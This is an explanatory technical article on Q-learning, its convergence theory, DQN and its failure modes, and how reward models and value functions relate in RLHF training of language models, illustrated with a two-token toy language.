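# Q-learning, its descendants, and the training of language models on learned rewards

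## Values, policies and rewards learned from people

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what it does, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is among the best-known methods. The agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring and corrects the estimate as rewards come in.

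Since 2022, reinforcement learning has also become a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and their choices determine the reward. In what sense is Q-learning the foundation of today's reinforcement learning, and does that sense include RLHF?

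"Foundation" might mean direct descent, where one algorithm is a modification of another. In that sense the standard form of RLHF falls outside the Q-learning family, since Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies the algorithms that popularised it as policy-gradient methods, which have a different origin. The word might also mean a shared stock of ideas about value. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, make the strong claim that all efficient methods for sequential decision problems learn or compute values as an intermediate step. Practice with language models has since cast some doubt on that claim. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the methods now in use and found that the default ones learn no value function. But these methods still compare each answer's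 reward with an average over other answers to the same prompt, which is a rough estimate of a value. Whether they therefore draw on the theory of value depends on how "value" is defined.

### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then returns a reward r and a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The policy, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards:

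G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count for more. Barto, in a handbook chapter also called *Reinforcement Learning*, says discounting is used for mathematical convenience, because it is the simplest way to handle an interaction with no fixed end, where a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit.

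The same state can lead to different returns because the environment and the policy can both involve chance, so the theory works with averages. The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when π chooses every action. The Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. V^π(s) is therefore the average of the Q-values in s, weighted by how often π takes each action. The advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

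Q*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally without knowing anything else, by taking the available action with the highest Q-value. An agent that knows only state values generally also needs to know where each action leads.

Both kinds of Q-value satisfy a Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

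Q^π(s,a) = E[ r + γ V^π(s′) ], where V^π(s′) is the average of Q^π(s′,a′) over the actions a′ that π may take

Q*(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′,a′) ], where the maximum runs over all actions a′

E is the expected value over what the environment may do. The equations differ only in how they treat the next action, at s′. The equation for Q^π averages over the actions the policy might take there, while the equation for Q* uses the value of the best action. A small example shows how much this difference can matter.

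### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Yang and colleagues treat this as a decision process in which the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model itself, which already assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next state is the current state with the new token added, so the only randomness comes from the policy. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends.

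Suppose a language has two tokens, A and B, and every answer to a given prompt is two tokens long. The answer AA has a reward of 1, AB has a reward of 0, and BA and BB each have a reward of 0.8. There is no discount. An untrained model follows the "uniform policy", picking each token with probability one half.

| Text so far | Next token | Q under the uniform policy | Advantage under the uniform policy | Q* |
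|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | A | 0.5 | −0.15 | 1 |
| (none) | B | 0.8 | +0.15 | 0.8 |
| A | A | 1 | +0.5 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Under the uniform policy, A is the worse first token because it leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 0.5, while B always leads to 0.8. Under Q* the order is reversed, because starting with A and then choosing the best second token always leads to 1. Both columns are correct, because a Q-value always depends on an assumption about what comes next. A is the better first token only if the policy follows it with a second A more than 80 per cent of the time.

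Because the next state is certain, the Q-value of a token equals the state value of the text with that token added, when there is no reward before the end and no discount. For example, Q(start, A) equals V(A). A network that predicts state values for every stretch of text therefore also predicts Q-values, even if its designers don't call it a Q-network.

The discussion so far has taken the token-level view, in which each token is an action. The completion-level view treats the whole answer as one action with one reward. The example then has four actions with an average reward of 0.65 under the uniform policy, so the advantages are +0.35 for AA, −0.65 for AB and +0.15 each for BA and BB. The token-level advantages in an answer add up to its completion-level advantage, as −0.15 and +0.5 add up to +0.35 for AA, but the two views distribute the credit differently. Training that applies the completion-level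 advantage to every token pushes the first A up by 0.35 when the answer is AA and down by 0.65 when it is AB. The average is −0.15, the correct token-level figure, but a single answer may push A in the wrong direction, and it takes many samples for the noise to cancel.

The choice of view also bears on why Q-learning is rare in this field. In *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that language model training still uses ideas from value learning, but they attribute its minor role largely to the size of the action space, because no table or network can list a value for every possible output. This argument is strong if each action is a whole completion, since the number of possible completions grows exponentially with length, but it is weaker if each action is a single token. Yang and colleagues give vocabularies of 32,000 to 150,000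 tokens, far more than the few buttons of a video game, but a language model already computes one number for each token at every step.

Nearly everyone who trains language models sets the discount factor γ to 1. Lambert explains that the reward applies to the answer as a whole, so discounting would reduce the weight of early tokens for no good reason. A γ below 1 would also shrink the final reward of longer answers and so favour short ones. Yang and colleagues consider this a possible but little-tried way to control length. Lambert expects that discounting may matter again for models that take long series of real actions, such as running code or browsing the web.

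### Learning values, or adjusting the policy

The Bellman equations describe true values, which nobody knows when training starts. One way to estimate them is to wait until the end and record the return that actually came (a Monte Carlo estimate). The alternative is bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate of value towards a target that itself contains an estimate of value. The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

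δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The TD error is the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the current estimate for s. Under the same uniform policy as before, if the estimates are already right and the model opens with A, the TD error is 0 + 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, which is exactly the advantage of A. Lambert derives this equality for language models in general, and it depends on the current state and action fully determining the next state.

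The estimates are wrong at first, however. If they all start at zero and the model writes AA, the first token produces a TD error of 0 and the second produces an error of 1. The first token gets credit only on a later visit, after the estimate for the text "A" has risen, so information about reward travels backwards one step at a time. Errors in the estimates travel the same way. If the estimate for "A" were 2 by accident, opening with A would produce a TD error of +1.35 with no reward to justify it. This is a drawback of bootstrapping, which allows an agent to learn before the outcome is known.

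Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the value of each action and derive a policy from those estimates, typically by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, making actions that turned out better than expected more likely and the rest less likely.

Many systems use a learned value function, called the critic, to help train a policy, called the actor. The critic usually estimates V, the expected return, which the policy-gradient step uses to calculate the advantage, or how much better than expected an action is. The actor can also rely on the critic more directly, by learning to choose the actions with the highest Q-values. Yang and colleagues found no examples of this second method being used with language models.

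On-policy methods learn only from what the current policy has just produced, while off-policy methods can also use data from older versions of the policy or from other sources, such as answers that people wrote. Q-learning is off-policy because its update, which the next section sets out, takes the maximum over next actions from the equation for Q*, and that maximum does not depend on how the data was generated. In the example, a file containing all four answers and their rewards would be enough to find Q*, whatever the source of the answers. A policy-gradient method can reuse such a file only if it weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the original source. Yang and colleagues point out that these ratios can vary so much that learning becomes unstable.

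### Rewards learned from comparisons

So far the rewards have been given. No formula exists for rewarding answers to a request like "explain this poem to a child", so RLHF learns the reward from human judgement. The usual procedure starts with a model trained to predict text. Developers first tune it by supervised learning on examples of instructions with good responses. They then collect several answers to each of many prompts, ask people which answers they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to raise the scores. OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first to do this at scale, in 2022, using a policy-gradient algorithm called PPO.

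People compare answers because they find it easier than giving each one an absolute mark, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of 1952. Sun, Shen and Ton note that it and its refinements have served since the 1950s to rate players of board games and sports. It assumes that every answer y has a score r(y), and that the probability of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ is

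P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If the rewards in the example are Bradley-Terry scores, people will prefer AA to AB about 73 per cent of the time, AA to BA about 55 per cent, and will be evenly split between BA and BB. Only differences matter. Adding 10 to all four scores would change none of these probabilities, so a score from a reward model has no meaning by itself, only in comparison with other answers to the same prompt.

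In practice the reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. InstructGPT's developers had people rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs each. According to Lambert, they found that pairs from one prompt are so similar that a reward model overfits if training shuffles them in among all the others. They therefore kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged the loss over them.

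It is a considerable assumption that one number can represent what people want. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* traces the justification to a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that preferences fit a single utility function if they obey certain axioms. The lecture then argues that preferences in RLHF obey practically none of them. For instance, these preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. They can also be circular. If people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no three scores can reproduce the pattern, so the fitted reward model will be wrong about at least one of the pairs.

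A language model trained only to maximize such scores would soon produce text unlike the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from a fixed reference policy π_ref, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the reference to write a given answer, averaged over the trained model's own answers. If the reference in the example is the uniform policy, which writes AA a quarter of the time, a model that always writes AA is four times as likely to do so, and the divergence is log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the model's reward of 1 falls to 0.86, still above the reference's 0.65. With β = 0.5, it falls to 0.31, and the model would have done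 better not to change.

### Why a reward model is not a Q-function

Reward models and Q-functions are easy to confuse, because each is a network that takes in text and outputs a number for how good that text is. A reward model scores finished behaviour, while a Q-function predicts the reward still to come and so must assume something about how the behaviour will continue. The reward model in the example gives AA a score of 1, regardless of which policy wrote it or how likely that policy was to write it. Its score for the single token A, the start of an answer, is not meaningful, because nobody compared partial answers. That token does have a Q-value, which is 0.5 if the uniform policy writes the rest of the answer and 1 if the best policy does.

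According to Lambert, a reward model learns from comparisons between complete answers, while a value function learns by regression to predict, at every point in the text, the return that followed. In RLHF, the reward model takes the place of the environment and normally stays fixed during reinforcement learning. The value function, or critic, has to change along with the policy because it predicts that policy's future returns.

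Leaving aside the KL penalty, the Q-value of the final token is the reward model's score for the finished answer, because no later rewards remain to predict. If the whole completion is treated as a single action, this is true of every action, so the reward model is a trivial Q-function.

An outcome reward model, which developers use mostly for mathematics, is similar to a value function. After each token, it gives the probability that the answer will turn out correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, that probability is the expected return, so the model has in effect learned the state values of whichever policy wrote its training answers. For example, if AA is correct and AB is incorrect, an outcome reward model trained on the uniform policy's answers would give the text "A" a probability of 0.5. Trained on answers from a model that nearly always follows A with A, it would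 give the same text a probability close to 1. Lambert distinguishes outcome reward models from value functions because they learn from a fixed set of labelled answers rather than fresh ones from the current policy.

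## Q-learning with a table

In the 1980s, researchers had two main tools for computing values. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds optimal values by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly, but it requires advance knowledge of the probability of each next state and the reward for each action. Temporal-difference learning requires only experience, but its basic form predicts how well a given policy will do without improving it. In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Anderson combined it with a policy that improved during learning, in a program that learned to balance a pole on a cart.

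Watkins recalls on his web page *Turing Award 2025* that Sutton gave him the 1983 paper at a workshop in California in 1987, and that he could not see what theory explained the algorithm's success. He found a framework in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming in his employer's library. The book assumed full knowledge of the environment, so Watkins asked what an animal could learn if it lived in the environment and met one state at a time. He answered in his Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), that the animal could learn the optimal values of actions directly, without a model of its surroundings and without remembering situations for more than a short time.

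### The update rule

The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s,a), for every action in every state. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes that one entry and leaves the rest alone:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and is set to zero if the episode has ended. The sum r + γ max Q(s′,a′) is the target. The term in square brackets is the TD error, here for a Q-value. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this error that the update corrects.

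The target approximates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for Q*. That equation averages over every possible next state, while the update uses only the one that occurred, so the agent needs no model of the environment. The update also replaces the true Q* in the equation with the current table's estimates, a substitution called bootstrapping.

This example uses the two-token language with α = 0.5, no discount, and every entry starting at zero. Q(A,B) is the entry for writing B when the text so far is "A". The model writes AA twice and then AB. The table below shows the entries after each answer, and its last column gives the result of a different rule, SARSA.

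| Answer | Q(A,A) | Q(A,B) | Q(start,A) | Q(start,A) under SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AB | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

As in the earlier example of bootstrapping, reward moves back one step per visit. The first answer raises only Q(A,A), which moves halfway to the reward of 1. The second gives the opening A a target of 0.5, so its entry rises to 0.25. In a 24-token answer, the first token's entry would stay at zero until the 24th visit to the same answer, when it would rise to about 0.00000006 at this step size. Watkins shows the same effect in a teaching picture of a half-trained agent on a 500-by-500 grid, where value spreads slowly outwards from the target.

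The third answer receives no reward, yet the entry for its first token rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The target for that token is 0.75, the larger of Q(A,A) and Q(A,B), regardless of which token the model writes next. A bad second token therefore does not lower the first token's target. If all four answers keep recurring, Q(start,A) approaches 1 and Q(start,B) approaches 0.8, the values of Q* in the earlier table. A model that always picks the token with the highest entry then writes AA.

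### SARSA, and the need to explore

SARSA takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. It replaces the maximum in the target with the entry for the action the agent takes next. In the third answer that action is B, whose entry is 0, so the target is 0 and Q(start,A) falls to 0.125. SARSA is on-policy, meaning its entries estimate the value of what the agent actually does, including its mistakes.

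The better rule depends on how the agent will behave after training. *Lecture 12* (2026), from a McGill University course, illustrates this with a grid that has a cliff along one side. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, and it moves at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off. SARSA finds a longer, safer path and collects more reward during training.

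The agent in this experiment explores with the usual epsilon-greedy rule. With probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest entry. Suppose the two-token model uses ε = 0.5 throughout. After an opening A it will write the better second token three times in four, so SARSA's value for A settles at 0.75, below the 0.8 for B. Q-learning's value for A is still 1. If the finished model keeps choosing at random that often, B is the better opening. The same consideration applies to language models, because they usually sample their tokens instead of always taking the most likely one.

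Without exploration, Q-learning can miss the best answer. If the first two answers happen to be BA, Q(start,B) rises to 0.2 while Q(start,A) is still zero. A model that always takes the highest entry will then open with B forever, getting a reward of 0.8 each time and never finding the answer with reward 1. High starting values would make it try everything, but Watkins warns that this causes far too much exploration when there are many states. He describes reinforcement learning as "half an algorithm", the other half being the control of exploration.

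Q-learning allows exploration to be separate from learning. Singh and colleagues explain that a convergence proof for an on-policy method must specify the exploration in more detail, because the updates depend so heavily on the actions taken. SARSA's random choices have to fade over time for it to reach Q*, whereas Q-learning can reach Q* from data produced by an agent that always acts at random.

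### Why the table converges

Watkins's thesis contained a sketch of a convergence proof. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student in Edinburgh, told him that it did not establish convergence with probability 1, and the two published a corrected proof together. The theorem in Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, concerns a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. Every entry converges to Q*(s,a) with probability 1 under these conditions:

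- The table has a separate entry for each pair of state and action.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The rewards are bounded.
- For each pair, the step sizes add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum is infinite, so the updates can overcome a starting error of any size, and the sum of their squares is finite, so the effect of chance in individual rewards and next states dies away. A constant step size of 0.5 fails the condition, but it works in the two-token language only because nothing there is random except the model's own choices.

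Watkins and Dayan prove the theorem with an imaginary card game. They write each step of experience on a card and stack the cards in order. To take an action in some state, a player goes down the stack to a card with that state and action and tosses a biased coin, which comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching, and receives the table's starting value if the stack runs out. The game is designed so that its optimal values exactly equal the entries Q-learning has computed so far. As the stack grows, the game behaves more and more like the real environment, so its optimal values approach Q*.

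Most modern accounts rely instead on a property of the Bellman equation. Write T for the operation that takes a whole table Q and returns a new one:

(TQ)(s,a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) ]

Q* is the table that T leaves unchanged. Now take any two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let d be the largest difference between them at any entry. After applying T to both, the rewards cancel, and the difference at any entry is

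γ | E[ max Q₁(s′,a′) − max Q₂(s′,a′) ] | ≤ γd

The inequality holds because two lists of numbers that differ by at most d in every place have maxima that differ by at most d, and averaging over next states cannot make the gap larger. T is therefore a contraction, meaning that each application multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most γ. Only one table can satisfy the equation, because T would leave two different solutions unchanged, but a contraction must bring them closer together. Repeated application of T also converges to Q* from any starting table. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error to less than 1 per cent of its original size.

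Each Q-learning update moves one entry of the table part of the way towards a random sample whose average is the corresponding entry of TQ. The conditions on visits and step sizes ensure that these partial, noisy updates converge to the same table as repeatedly applying T in full.

The argument fails when γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, because the distance may not shrink. Watkins and Dayan extend their proof to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end, and generating text of limited length is such a task. In the two-token language, two applications of T give Q* exactly. The first application corrects the entries for the second token, and the next uses those values to correct the entries for the first token.

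In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified a version of the convergence result in Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. This version does not require a separate step-size count for each state-action pair, which practitioners rarely use, but it assumes that the agent's behaviour stays fixed. It therefore does not cover an epsilon-greedy agent, whose behaviour shifts as its table changes. Watkins and Dayan's theorem does cover such an agent, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

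Neither result shows how long convergence takes. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that early theory dealt almost entirely with the limit of infinite data. For a version of Q-learning that updates every entry in each round, their bound on the number of rounds grows with the fourth power of 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 10,000.

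The maximum causes part of the difficulty. If BA and BB are both worth 0.8 but noisy rewards have left their entries at 0.7 and 0.9, the target for an opening B is 0.9. The maximum picks out whichever estimate is too high, and Chen and colleagues find that overestimation is a more serious problem for Q-learning than underestimation. In an example from the McGill lecture, one choice ends the episode with a reward of 0 and the other leads to a set of actions with random rewards averaging −0.1. Q-learning at first favors the second choice, which is worse, because some of those actions have happened to give high rewards. Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two tables. It chooses the best next action with one and reads that action's value from the other, which almost removes the bias in the example.

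### Why no table can hold text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to continue passages from books by 24 tokens. The number of possible continuations of a single passage is

50,257²⁴ ≈ 7 × 10¹¹²

or about 10¹¹³. A table for that passage would need slightly more entries than this, nearly all of them for the final token. Training used 2 million continuations, which would update at most 48 million entries. Even the first two tokens have about 2.5 billion combinations, and each new passage would need a table of its own.

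Nearly all of these continuations are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 10²⁴ plausible continuations. The underlying problem is that a table cannot generalise. Two answers that differ only in their first word share no entries after it, so the agent learns nothing about one from a reward for the other. Any method for text has to use the answers seen so far to estimate the value of new ones.

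### What the guarantee depends on

Watkins and Dayan called Q-learning a primitive form of learning that could be "the basis of far more sophisticated devices". It did become the basis of more sophisticated methods, but they kept the ideas behind the update more often than the conditions that made it safe. Different methods give up different combinations of four properties of the table.

The table's entries are independent, so lowering Q(A,B) has no effect on Q(B,B). A neural network computes all its values from shared weights, so correcting one value changes others. Watkins showed in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge when the values aren't stored in a table, and this became a practical problem once neural networks replaced tables.

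With a small table, the agent can also try every action in every state, so the rewards it receives will eventually correct a value that is too high by accident. If the agent never tries an action, or learns only from a fixed dataset, nothing corrects the error, and the maximum in the update may spread it to the values of earlier states.

Finding the maximum requires little computation when there are only two numbers to compare, and it is still feasible over a vocabulary of tokens. It is not feasible over all possible whole answers, or over every value of a continuous action such as the force in a robot's joint, so a method needs another way to find a good action in those cases.

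Finally, the reward is fixed and true. The theorem assumes that the average reward for an action in a given state never changes. This assumption fails if the reward model is repeatedly retrained on people's new judgements. A fixed reward model meets the assumption even if its rewards are wrong. If a faulty reward model gave BA a score of 1.1, Q-learning would converge to the optimal Q-values for that score, and the trained model would write BA every time.

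## DQN: Q-learning with a neural network

A neural network can estimate values for situations the agent has never met, but the convergence theorem no longer applies. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, used a small network to learn state values by playing against itself, and it reached a superhuman level. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), similar programs did less well at chess, Go and checkers, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice make a program explore. By the late 1990s, theorists had also shown that Q-learning with a network could diverge, meaning that its estimates could grow without limit. Most of the field then turned to linear value functions, which are weighted sums of features and have better convergence guarantees.

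Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind, a London company, returned to using neural networks. Their program, the deep Q-network (DQN), learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a console of the 1970s and 1980s, using only the screen image and changes in the score.

### Learning from the screen

DQN's input is the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It needs several frames because a single picture does not show which way a ball is moving. The network has one output for each joystick action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, so a single pass through it gives every Q-value that the maximum requires. Training reduces this loss:

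L(θ) = E[ ( r + γ max Q(s′,a′; θ⁻) − Q(s,a; θ) )² ]

Here θ is the network's current weights and θ⁻ is an earlier version of them. The expression in parentheses is the TD error from the table's update rule. Each training step treats the target as a fixed number and changes θ to bring Q(s,a) closer to it. If each Q-value had its own weight instead of sharing weights with the others, this would be exactly the table's update.

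Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, but the usual training methods for neural networks work best on independent examples. DQN therefore keeps its last million transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draws 32 of them at random for each update. The agent can then learn from the same experience many times. The buffer also guards against a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If moving left currently looks best, the newest data will mostly show the left side of the screen, and the network may fit that side at the expense of everything else. Replayed data comes from older policies, so the method has to be off-policy, which is the reason they give for choosing Q-learning. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the developers switched replay off.

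The 2013 program computed its targets with the same weights it was training. A version published in *Nature* in 2015 added a target network, a separate copy of the network used to compute the targets. The copy's weights θ⁻ stay fixed for many updates and are then reset to the current weights θ, so correcting a value does not immediately change its target.

The 2013 experiments tested DQN on seven games, using the same network design and learning settings for each. The human scores below come from an expert after about two hours of play on each game. The last column shows DQN's score on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human score is 100 per cent.

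| Game | Random play | DQN | Human | DQN on the human scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |

DQN beat the human at three games and was far behind at another three, and Mnih and colleagues attributed the poor results to those games' need for long-term strategies. Its average score beat those of earlier learning methods on all seven games, although those methods had the advantage of hand-designed features. The 2015 version played 49 games. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) report in *Rainbow* that DQN's median score was 79 per cent of the human level on the set of 57 games that later became standard.

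During training, the developers counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scores. An agent trained this way cannot distinguish large gains from small ones, and its Q-values estimate these altered rewards rather than the game's actual score.

### How the guarantee breaks

Suppose a network for the two-token language cannot distinguish "A" from "B" when it estimates the value of the second token. If all four answers are equally common in the data, it will value a second A at 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8, and a second B at 0.4. Both openings then have a target of 0.9, so the network cannot learn that A is better. If AA is nine times as common as BA, the shared value of a second A rises to 0.98. The mix of data affects only the speed of convergence in a table, but in a network it also affects the final values.

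Errors of this kind are bounded, but bootstrapping can make them worse. The convergence argument for the table relied on the Bellman operation T, which shrinks the largest error across the table's entries. Fitting a network instead minimises the average squared error, and this may raise the largest error. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* that T followed by such a fit is no longer guaranteed to be a contraction by any measure of distance.

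John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy published a very small example of what can then happen in 1997. State 1 leads to state 2, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both states is zero. The value function has a single weight w. It gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. Updating state 1 alone changes the weight as follows:

w ← w + α(2γw − w) = (1 + α(2γ − 1)) w

With a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. Lecture slides by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin start with w = 10, which gives state 1 a value of 10 and a target of 19.8. The first update raises w to 10.98, but it also raises the value of state 2 from 20 to 21.96, and with it the target for state 1, to 21.74. The gap between estimate and target therefore grows from 9.8 to 10.76. After 100 updates without any reward, w has grown more than 11,000-fold, to about 115,000.

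Sutton and Barto named the combination behind this result the "deadly triad". It consists of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, and the growth stops if any one of them is missing:

- Without function approximation, raising the value of state 1 leaves state 2 alone, so state 1 settles at 0.99 times whatever value state 2 has.
- Without bootstrapping, the target is the return that actually came, which is 0. Each update then multiplies w by 0.9.
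- Without off-policy data, the agent updates the states as often as it visits them. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain that it would then update state 2 several times for each update of state 1, and that this brings w back to zero.

DQN has all three ingredients, and its target network removes none of them. In the example, a frozen copy of w gives state 1 a fixed target of 1.98 times the copy. If the copy is renewed every 100 updates, w gets very close to that target before each renewal, so it nearly doubles each time. That is far slower than growing 11,000-fold, but ten renewals still multiply w by more than 900.

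Yet Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in their experiments. To find out how common it is, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. Rewards between −1 and 1 with a discount of 0.99 cannot add up to more than 100, so any larger estimate had to be wrong. Such estimates appeared in 61 per cent of the runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network, and much less often in the runs with one. Many passed a million, but none grew without limit, and they typically fell back below 100 later in training. In the two-state example, the values also shoot up and then return to zero if the value function has one more adjustable number. The triad therefore looks less deadly in deep networks than in the theory. But each run lasted only about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length, and an agent whose values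 are off by a factor of 10,000 may play badly for a long time before those values recover.

### Errors from the maximum

Even when training is stable, taking the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high, as it did in the table. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates average about zero, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. This bias grows with the number of actions, from about 0.56 for two to 2.51 for a hundred, and it would be more than 4 for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with independent errors.

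Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved that estimation errors from any source can make the maximum too high. If m actions have the same true value, and their estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the maximum is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The earlier example of BA and BB, both worth 0.8 but estimated at 0.7 and 0.9, meets this bound exactly: C is 0.01, m is 2, and the maximum is 0.1 too high. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states, where new errors add to it.

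Overestimation would do no harm if it raised every value by the same amount, because the agent only compares actions, but in practice the errors differ from state to state. In several Atari games, DQN's estimates ended far above the returns it obtained, and in some, its scores fell just as the overestimation began.

Double Q-learning, introduced in the previous section, would choose one of the ten worthless actions using one set of estimates and value it using a second, independent set. The errors in the second set don't affect the choice, so the result averages zero instead of 1.54. If the actions differ in value, the method can underestimate the highest value, because it will sometimes pick an inferior action and use that action's lower value.

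Double DQN applies the idea at almost no cost, because DQN already has two networks. The current network chooses the next action and the target network values it:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′,a; θ)

This made the estimates much more accurate, and the median score over 57 games rose from 79 to 117 per cent of the human level. But the target network is only an older copy of the current one, so the two tend to make the same mistakes. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that overestimation persists for this reason. They trained two Q-functions, as in the original method for tables. Their agent overestimated less than Double DQN and outscored it on 47 of the 57 games. They needed several adjustments to keep their agent stable, including making fewer updates per step of play and renewing the target networks less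 often.

A different error would remain even if the estimates had no noise. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified it in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018) and called it delusional bias. A function with limited capacity can express only some policies. The maximum does not account for this limit, so it may combine the best action in one state with the best action in another even when no setting of the weights would make the agent choose both.

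Their example has four states in a row, with a reward of 2 for an agent that moves forward from every one of them. A simple linear function cannot give "forward" the highest value in both state 2 and state 3, so no policy based on it can earn the reward this way. The best policy it can express takes an action in state 1 that earns 0.3 immediately and has a one-in-ten chance of leading straight to state 4, where the agent moves forward. This policy has an expected return of 0.5. Q-learning's updates to raise the value of moving forward in states 2 and 3 undo each other, and it settles on a policy worth 0.3. More data would not help. Lu and colleagues correct this by storing with each value the choices it depends on and discarding combinations that no policy can make. They argue that any network of fixed size has the same problem in principle, but their worked cases use small linear functions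 and do not show how much the problem would harm a large network.

### Which errors matter in practice

It is hard to tell from an agent's score which of the many possible causes made it fail. Fu and colleagues therefore used eight small problems, such as grid worlds and a car on a hill, for which they could compute the true Q-values. They replaced the algorithm's approximations with exact calculations, one at a time, and observed how the results changed. They then checked several of the trends on simulated robots.

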